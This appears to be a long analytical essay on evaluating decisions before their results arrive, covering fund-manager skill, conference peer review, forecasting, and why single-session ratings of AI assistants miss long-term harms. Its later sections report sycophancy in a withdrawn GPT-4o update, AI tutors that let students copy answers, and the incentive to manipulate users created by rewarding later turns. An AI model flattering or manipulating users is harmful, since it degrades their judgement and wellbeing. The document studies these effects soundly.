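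| Position among funds | Luck alone | Actual, before expenses | Actual, after expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.19 | −2.84 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.47 |

Before expenses, the best funds did better than luck would explain and the worst did worse, so managers do seem to differ in skill. After expenses, even the funds at the 95th percentile did slightly worse than lucky funds with an alpha of zero.

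Fama and French estimate that true alphas before expenses have a standard deviation of about 1.25 per cent a year. The estimate is fairly precise, with a likely range of 0.75 to 1.75 per cent, because it draws on thousands of funds. But the average fund had only 112 months of returns. If the luck in a fund's yearly returns has a standard deviation of 6 per cent, a manager with a true alpha of 1.25 per cent would need 92 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2. Researchers can therefore show that some managers are skilled long before they can identify those managers.

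In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) tried to count the funds that look good only by luck. They illustrate their method with a population in which 75 per cent of funds have a true alpha of zero after costs. If 5 per cent of these zero-alpha funds look good by luck, they make up 3.75 per cent of all funds. About 5.6 per cent of all funds look good, so roughly two-thirds of the funds that look good are lucky.

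Barras and colleagues applied this method to 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that, after costs, 75.4 per cent had a true alpha of zero, 24.0 per cent had a negative alpha and 0.6 per cent had a positive alpha, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before expenses, the estimated share with a positive alpha was 9.6 per cent.

These figures probably understate how many funds differ from zero. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2 per cent and found that the method classified 65 per cent of them as having zero alpha. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that Fama and French's method can also miss funds with large alphas, while a rival method by Kosowski and colleagues detects skill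 too often when no fund has any. A manager may fail these tests only because their record is too short.

### Choosing before the evidence is in

Investors don't have to wait for a t-statistic of 2 before choosing a fund, but they should heavily discount what they see. If true alphas average zero before expenses, with Fama and French's standard deviation of 1.25 per cent, and yearly luck has a standard deviation of 6 per cent, the best estimate of a manager's true alpha is her average so far multiplied by

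1.25² / (1.25² + 6²/n)

The estimated share of a manager's outperformance that reflects skill is about 4 per cent after one year, 30 per cent after ten years and 50 per cent after 23 years. A manager who beat the benchmark by 4 per cent a year for a decade would therefore have an estimated alpha of 1.2 per cent before expenses, and expenses of 1 per cent would take most of that. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* describes research that attributes about 92 per cent of the differences in fund performance to noise, which is roughly consistent with the one-year estimate.

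A fund's track record can still be useful after allowing for luck. Barras and colleagues tested a strategy that each year chose the funds with the best records, and was more selective when more of those funds were likely to have been lucky. From 1980 to 2006 it earned an alpha of 1.45 per cent a year. Because the strategy held many funds, it could succeed without confidently identifying any one manager as skilled.

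The calculation also assumes that skill stays constant, but managers leave and competitors copy their ideas. Barras and colleagues estimated that the share of funds with a positive alpha after costs fell from 14.4 per cent in early 1990 to 0.6 per cent in late 2006. An investor who needs 36 years of returns might prove that a manager was skilled only after the manager had lost her advantage. Many funds don't last that long. CFA Institute counts 1,227 US large-company funds at the start of 1999, and 745 of them had closed or merged within 19 years.

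### Skill that investors never receive

A skilled manager can also lose her alpha by attracting too much money. She may have enough good ideas to invest $40 million well but not $10 billion. If investors add a lot of money to her fund after a good run, her percentage return falls even if she is as skilled as before.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, measure skill in dollars. They multiply a fund's alpha, its return above its benchmark before fees, by the amount of money it manages, and call the result value added. Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by 2 per cent a month on about $40 million, which made his value added less than $1 million a month. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2 per cent a month, but on assets that grew to over $10 billion, which made his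 value added more than $20 million a month. His value added rose more than 20-fold even though his alpha fell by 90 per cent.

In data on about 6,000 funds up to 2011, Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year. Funds that had added the most tended to keep doing so for as long as ten years, which would be hard to explain by luck. The average depends on a minority of large successes, since only 43 per cent of funds were estimated to have added value and the median fund lost about $20,000 a month. *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Gagliardini, Scaillet and Barras, 2022) adjusts for bias in such estimates and finds that most funds added value.

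Investors got almost none of the value that fund managers added. Berk and van Binsbergen found an average alpha after fees that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, because fund companies collected the value as fees on more and more money. Barras and colleagues estimated that, among the funds that attracted the most new money, 18 per cent had a positive alpha in the five years up to the inflow, but only 2.4 per cent did in the following five years. Investors who waited for a good record before buying mostly bought too late to benefit from it.

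Fama and French disagree that investors broke even. They find that funds as a group trailed their benchmarks by about 0.8 to 1 per cent a year after expenses. Much of the dispute is about which benchmark is fairer, and twenty more years of returns would not settle that. Fama and French compare funds with calculated portfolios that ignore trading costs, such as one that favours cheap shares. Berk and van Binsbergen use index funds from the investment company Vanguard that people could buy at the time. They argue that a manager who used a profitable strategy before it was widely known deserves credit for finding it.

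### Financial advice that can be judged at once

Picking investments is only part of a financial adviser's work, and clients can judge some of the rest on the day they receive it. Fees are the clearest case. If $100,000 grows at 6 per cent a year, it becomes about $574,000 after 30 years, but an extra fee of 1 per cent a year reduces that to about $432,000. The client knows the fee in advance and pays it whatever the market returns.

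Fees also explain much of the poor performance that takes decades to measure. Barras and colleagues estimate that only 4.5 per cent of funds had a negative alpha before expenses, compared with 24.0 per cent after them. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expect a portfolio of low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3 per cent of active funds. A few good years are not a strong enough reason for an adviser to recommend an expensive fund.

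A client can check diversification almost as quickly. If each share has a standard deviation of 40 per cent a year and any two shares have a correlation of 0.25, spreading money equally across 20 shares reduces the standard deviation to about 21 per cent. If the shares all have the same expected return, spreading the money doesn't change the client's expected return. An adviser who leaves a client's savings in shares of the client's employer has therefore made a mistake, even if those shares later double. The mistake is worse because the client could lose his job and his savings together.

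Tax errors are often just as easy to find. Suppose a country taxes gains on shares at 15 per cent if they were held for over a year and at 35 per cent otherwise. An adviser who sells shares with a $50,000 gain a week too early costs the client $10,000. An accountant can find the mistake from the dates on the paperwork. The adviser might argue that the price was about to fall, but that would be a forecast, and one sale is almost no evidence of her skill at forecasting.

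Other advice can be judged only later. The right amount to save depends on how long the client lives and what he will need, which a statement of fees can't show. An adviser may also be most useful in a crash, when she can persuade a frightened client not to sell everything at the bottom. A client who hires her during a long boom could pay her for ten years before finding out whether she can do that.

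## Can research and strategy be judged before their results?

Researchers can often tell whether a result is correct long before anyone knows whether it is important. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, and another laboratory may be able to repeat an experiment within months. A result's importance depends on what other people later do with it. In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson published a method for fitting lines and planes to scattered points, an early form of what statisticians now call principal component analysis. The mathematics was correct from the start, but *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) dates the surge in citations of Pearson's paper to 2002.

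### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Journals and conferences have to choose papers before their long-term results are known, so they rely on the judgement of other researchers. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence tested the consistency of this process while choosing papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They revisit the test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26 per cent). Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 36 per cent. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

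The conference repeated the test in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a second round of reviewing would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) puts that year's disagreement rate at 23 per cent.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to personal opinion. They treated each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts:

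score = f + b + ε

Here f is the quality that all of a paper's reviewers recognise, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After removing b, f and ε contributed almost equally to the variation in scores.

Better agreement wouldn't prove that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would be consistent but wrong. To see whether reviewers had recognised important work, they counted each paper's citations seven years later and took the logarithm, so that a few hugely cited papers would not dominate the result.

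| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score barely predicted later citations. Reviewers' confidence was the best predictor, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to review and to use. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

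Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. Some of this contrast would appear even if reviewers judged both equally well. Accepted papers are roughly the top quarter, so their scores lie close together and can't explain much of the difference in their citations. If scores and citations followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions, and the committee accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The measured correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, and its difference from 0.15 is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

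### Papers that wait decades

Seven years may also be too soon. Ke and colleagues examined the citation histories of 22 million papers, looking for "Sleeping Beauties", which attract few citations for years and then suddenly attract many. To measure this, they draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and add up how far the actual citations fall below the line:

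B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

In year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line and cₜ is the number of citations. The sum runs from publication to the peak year. If a paper gets no citations until its tenth year and then gets 20, the line rises by two a year and B is 90. If its citations instead rise by two a year to the same peak, B is zero. These are some of the papers with the highest values of B.

| Paper | Published | Citations surged | Wait |
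|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 96 years |
| Pearson on lines and planes of closest fit | 1901 | 2002 | 101 years |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 49 years |
| Wilson on estimating a proportion | 1927 | 1999 | 72 years |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 59 years |

Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays, with no natural boundary between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80 per cent got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, which would make their importance especially hard for reviewers to foresee. A sociologist reviewing Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group could hardly have known that network scientists would adopt its data as a standard test 25 years later.

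Recognition can come after a long delay, but few neglected papers ever receive it. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a Sleeping Beauty. A funder who ignored all such papers would rarely be wrong, but could miss a few that were very important.

### What citations measure

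Citations are only a rough measure of importance. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations don't measure adoption by industry, influence on public policy or effects on public understanding. People may also cite a paper to criticise it, or use a method so routinely that they stop citing its inventor.

A surge in citations can also come long after recognition. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper was famous well before 1994, and the physicist Niels Bohr published a reply within months. Science produces far more papers than it did in 1935, so an old paper can gain more citations each year without becoming more important. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that differences in citation habits make papers from different periods or fields hard to compare.

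The decision to accept or reject a paper can also affect its later citation count. Cortes and Lawrence expected accepted papers to gain citations from being published earlier and from appearing at the conference, so they analysed accepted and rejected papers separately. In many models of citation, papers with more citations attract new ones faster. If that is right, a paper accepted by luck could gain citations partly because it was accepted, and those citations could later seem to justify the decision.

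The near-zero correlation among accepted papers shows that a high score from reviewers is a poor forecast of influence. It doesn't prove that reviewers can't recognise good research, because they may have rewarded careful experiments that few people needed to cite.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Funders and supervisors often have to judge research even earlier, when it is only a proposal. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such judgements hold up once the research is done. Their earlier study had collected ideas for language-model research from 49 researchers and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts rated the ideas without knowing who had written them, and on average preferred the AI's.

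Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their topics, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas within each topic. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 new experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

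| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. They also ended lower on every measure, but with so few projects, the differences in final scores could be due to chance.

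The first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, and some assumed it would. One called an AI idea's prospects "pretty hard to predict" but thought it would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had paid little attention to in the proposals.

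Some AI proposals required more than the researchers could deliver. One called for native speakers of several languages to assess a model's answers, which helped excite the first reviewers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human assessment. Six AI projects made similar substitutions, but excluding them did not change the main result.

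Within each group, the early ratings also did little to predict which ideas would score best later. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few projects, the true correlation for AI ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Most of the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, so reviewers might predict results better in other kinds of research. The second scores were also given before anyone knew whether the finished papers would be influential.

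### AI agents and open-ended research

Developers of AI research agents have submitted their systems' papers to conferences as evidence of quality. One acceptance is weak evidence if the developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, ten independent submissions give a 65 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 a central research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote those submissions then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. They had already spent months on the same question, so they could spot mistakes that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

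They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had searched the literature, repaired faulty computing equipment and run hundreds of experiments. The original researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but the agents abandoned them after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data.

One agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to a model had changed. After several signals failed, it concluded that no such signal inside the model could work and wrote a paper about the negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap".

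AI reviewers recognised many of the same faults, and the agents never recommended acceptance when they reviewed their own drafts. However, the AI reviews mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They saw similar failures when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they planned further tests with newer models, including Opus 5. The results cover particular systems on two questions and do not establish a lasting limit.

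The flaws in these papers were visible before anyone cited them. Someone who knows the subject can spot an unsupported conclusion as soon as a paper is delivered, but it is much harder to tell at that point which of several sound papers will matter in 20 years.

### One decision gives one result

Even the delayed outcome of a strategy may be weak evidence of how good the decision was. A company that enters a new market might fail because a war closes that market, or succeed because its main rival collapses.

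Suppose a good strategist's major decisions succeed 60 per cent of the time and a bad one's succeed 40 per cent of the time. A shareholder initially thinks the chief executive is equally likely to be either. One success should raise her estimate of the probability that he is good from 50 to only 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that he is good, she would need to see eight more successes than failures. A good strategist would take 40 decisions, on average, to build that lead.

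An investment fund at least produces a new return every year, whereas a chief executive may make only a few major decisions before retiring, and their results may all depend on the same economic boom.

People tend to infer too much about a decision from a single result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. If 70 is the life expectancy of those who survive the operation, it adds nearly four years on average.

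The students gave the doctor's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They had the same information about the odds in both versions, so the result gave them no reason to change their view of the decision. Across all the matched cases, they rated the decision higher in the successful version 44 per cent of the time, higher in the unsuccessful version 9 per cent, and the same in both 46 per cent.

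Each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 online participants that did not use this design. In other experiments, Baron and Hershey found that people who thought they should ignore the outcome still let it affect their ratings.

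Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. A doctor may know things about the patient that an outside judge doesn't, so a death can be evidence that the doctor ignored a warning. Outcomes are also useful when the decision maker has reason to hide what he knew, and a series of similar results can correct mistaken beliefs about the odds. The bias is changing a verdict when the outcome provides no such information.

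### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-range political forecasts can test judgement over the time that strategies take to work. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance of events such as the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts could not be settled until 2022.

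The results use AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Since these events are rare, someone who always forecast no change would be right most of the time but would score only 0.5.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 on 25-year nuclear forecasts and generalists scored 0.89. The specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast. Borders were harder to predict, with scores of 0.86 over five years and at least 0.75 over all periods. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists did no better than generalists on border forecasts.

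These scores are far above chance, but they don't show that people can foresee the results of most strategies. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose to ask about things that change slowly. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the questions were probably easier than those in other forecasting tournaments and that the forecasters may have been unusually good.

AUC also only measures whether forecasters ranked the risks correctly. A forecaster who gave a 50 per cent chance to every country that later built a bomb and a 40 per cent chance to every country that didn't would get a perfect score. A government that took those percentages literally would prepare for far too many nuclear powers.

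Most old forecasts are harder to score than these. Open Philanthropy, a funder that examined historical forecasts, notes that many were too vague to judge right or wrong. A company's promise to "lead the industry" by 2040 is similarly hard to score, because its directors can decide then what counts as leading. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the agency that measured the relevant quantity has stopped.

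### Judging the reasoning

One response is to judge a decision by its reasoning and ignore the result. This follows Baron and Hershey's principle that information that arrives after a decision can't make the decision better or worse. Evaluators also don't have to wait for the result, since they can read the argument the day it is made.

Judging a decision before its results works only if the evaluator knows what the decision maker knew and can recognise good reasoning. Directors usually know more about their company than shareholders do, and they can write a persuasive case for a decision they made for other reasons.

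Expertise doesn't reliably solve the second problem. The experts who scored Si and colleagues' proposals read the whole argument for each idea, but their scores poorly predicted how the projects turned out. NeurIPS reviewers read finished papers with experiments and still could not tell which accepted papers would be influential. But Kirgis and colleagues' graders could explain exactly why an agent's conclusion did not follow from its experiments. Evaluators can therefore be more confident in a specific fault they find in an argument than in their ranking of arguments without obvious faults.

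Tetlock and colleagues' results suggest that the value of expert judgement also varies by subject. A government had good reason to prefer a specialist's estimate on nuclear weapons, but specialists had no such advantage on borders. The researchers had to score many forecasts to find this difference, because the specialists' arguments might have sounded equally convincing on both subjects.

A board could get some of this evidence by asking a strategist to write down forecasts along with the plan. She might give a 70 per cent chance that costs fall by a fifth within two years and a 20 per cent chance that a rival enters the market. The board could then check several results from one strategy, some of them early. These would show how well she understands the market, although she could forecast it well and still choose the wrong plan.

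The board should also record its opinion of her reasoning before the results arrive. If it waits until the strategy has failed, it may judge her more harshly because of the failure, as the students in Baron and Hershey's study did with the surgeon whose patient died.

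## What do ratings of single sessions miss?

People who work with an AI assistant over several weeks usually rate one conversation at a time, if they rate anything, and may never rate the project as a whole. A board that reviews a strategy, by contrast, can at least read the whole plan.

A project spread over many sessions differs from one long task even when both take the same number of hours. If a consultant spends 40 hours on a single report, the client acts only after reading it. If she gets the same advice in 40 conversations, she acts on each one before the next, signing contracts, spending money and coming to rely on the help. A misunderstanding in the first week can then shape dozens of decisions before anyone looks at the work as a whole.

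### Five good sessions and a failed project

Suppose a baker has £100,000 to open a second shop and plans it with an AI assistant in five weekly sessions. She mentions the £100,000 in the first session but doesn't say that about £40,000 of it must cover six months' rent and wages. The assistant draws up a budget that allocates the full £100,000 to building work and equipment.

| Session | What she gets | Her rating out of 5 | Cost of correcting the budget at this point |
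|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear budget | 5 | Nothing |
| 2 | A floor plan | 5 | £1,000 for new drawings |
| 3 | An order for two ovens | 5 | £8,000 in cancellation fees |
| 4 | A contract with a builder | 4 | £25,000 to get out of the contract |
| 5 | A timetable for opening | 5 | Too late, as she has spent the money |

The shop opens on time but closes when the owner can't pay the staff. She rated the sessions carefully, and her average rating was 4.8. The floor plan was good for somebody with £100,000 to spend on fitting out a shop, but she had less than that.

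Two other problems left her ratings unchanged. In session 2 she said the landlord had to approve any change to the shopfront, but the assistant kept no record of the conversation and left the approval out of the builder's contract. She used to check her cash every month, but stopped after session 3 because the assistant's tables looked so thorough. That check would probably have exposed the wrong budget before she signed the contract.

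Suppose a different assistant starts with a dozen questions about money. She finds this tedious and gives the first session a 3, then rates the other four as before. The average falls to 4.4, but the shop survives. A developer who compared the two assistants by their session ratings would choose the first one, even though it ruined her.

Small risks also add up over a project. If one session in ten introduces a fatal mistake that nobody catches later, 90 per cent of sessions are sound, but only 59 per cent of five-session projects and 12 per cent of twenty-session projects succeed.

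### Practice scores and exam scores

Taking an assistant away is one way to find out whether people have come to depend on it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, using OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

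Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, whose instructions were to give hints rather than answers and included the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

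The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind the published percentages. The table converts them to marks out of 100. Each tool's mark is the average for students without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

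The direction of the GPT Base result is clearer than its size, because the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 30 per cent lower. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 9 per cent lower to 7 per cent higher, so the safeguards removed most of the harm but produced no detectable gain in learning.

Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor gave higher estimates of their own exam performance than students without AI did. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time for an AI's help than students without AI were. A developer who asked students to rate the sessions would have had no warning of the lost learning.

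Bastani and colleagues think that students copied GPT Base's answers instead of working them out. The most common opening messages either asked for the answer or repeated the question. Practice marks counted towards final grades, so copying brought an immediate reward. GPT Base was right only about half the time when asked for an answer, but it doesn't seem to have taught students the wrong methods, since they did no worse on exam questions that matched the practice problems where it tended to reason badly.

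The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to students who use such a tool for years. But an unaided test can reveal, within 90 minutes, a loss that the students don't notice.

A later experiment in a different setting found the opposite effect. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they studied a textbook for an exam that offered a reward. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it freely did better than those who first had to read on their own, so restrictions don't always help. This may be because the students were preparing for an exam rather than handing in practice answers for marks, and so gained little by copying.

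Losing an assistant may also affect how hard people try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. The people who had used it then did worse than the others and gave up more readily, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

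### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

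The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with changes to the model's use of memory and recent data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings may therefore not have been the main cause.

Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of the company's launch tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

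In its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

Measuring long-term satisfaction would help only if people eventually tire of flattery. Someone who still enjoys it after six months will report high long-term satisfaction too. OpenAI also recognised this fault within two days of the full release, so a longer wait was not what exposed it. The earlier ratings missed it because they measured whether users liked the replies, and users apparently did.

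### Following users for weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment on the effects of AI flattery. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Every other day, participants in the AI groups discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers with their assigned AI.

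Session after session, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to follow the advice than people with the neutral AI. A developer relying on those ratings would have chosen the sycophantic AI. But over the three weeks, its users were less satisfied with their real-life social contacts, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for the neutral AI's users. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

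The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure. They found no sign that people with the sycophantic AI spent less time with others. A separate experiment suggests that letting users choose would not solve the problem. In that experiment, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging AI tended to praise its objectivity.

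Ratings can also change because people get used to an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had summaries of their earlier conversations, another had a summary of a survey they had filled in, and a third had no information about them. People's views of how competent and useful the model was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Two ratings of equally good advice could therefore differ because one was given on the first day and the other on the fifth.

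Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a day, so people who had tired of the model may be missing from the results. Developers face the same problem with ordinary users. If dissatisfied users leave an assistant, its average rating may rise because only satisfied users are still rating it.

Continued use doesn't prove benefit either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed chatbot users twice, links sustained use for companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But participants chose whether to use a companion, so people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) avoids this problem with a 28-day randomised trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.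 It concludes that AI support works better only for those who choose it, but shifts people's preferences whether or not they do.

Session ratings can miss benefits as well as harms. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with a well-being app began with about the same level of positive feelings as a control group, but were 0.23 standard deviations ahead by week 4 and 0.33 by week 6. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people using an exercise-coaching chatbot reported taking more steps over time, while their ratings of its usefulness barely changed. But time explained only 5 per cent of the variation in steps, and people may have had other reasons to walk more.

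Ratings given right after a session sometimes match the later outcome. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session designed to change how people thought about a breakup. Asked afterwards whether they would recommend it, participants gave it 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 from a control group that only answered survey questions. The chatbot group's distress fell, and the reduction lasted through a follow-up seven days later.

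### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Developers can also try to build later consequences into the rating of each reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by simulating how a conversation might continue after each reply. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played a user with a goal that it did not state fully at the start. The reward for a reply m was

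MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation)]

where E is the average over possible continuations and R is a score for the whole conversation. R rises with success at the task and with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and falls as the conversation gets longer.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes one, but its program also converts the text to lower case and removes common words such as "the", which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks what the user needs. A judge scoring the two replies for immediate helpfulness prefers the program, which looks finished. When the scoring includes the next two or three turns, the question scores higher because it leads to a correct program, while the ordinary model still fails to produce one after the user objects.

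Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5 per cent over the best untrained version, which was instructed to ask questions. This is a relative gain from a low base. The share of coding tests passed rose from 11 to 13 per cent, the share of mathematics problems solved rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, and a score for similarity to a target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8.

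They also had 201 people write a document with one of the models and rate the interaction every three turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner. Ratings of the trained model rose as the conversation went on, while ratings of the ordinary model fell, so a rating after three turns would have understated the difference.

The training also led the model to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it answered 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent before training, though it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent. Some users complained that it asked for information they had already given.

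Rewarding a reply for its effect on later turns also restores the incentive to manipulate users that myopic training removes. For long projects, a bigger limitation is that the simulation covers so little of what follows. Wu and colleagues considered two turns a good compromise between performance and the amount of computing needed, and the simulated user never experiences the result. Liang and colleagues went beyond the conversation by simulating what happens after a purchase. In the baker's case, the two-turn version would reward a question about the £100,000 if the rent came up a moment later, but not if the rent came up only when the first month's wages were due.

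## How much of paid work is of this kind?

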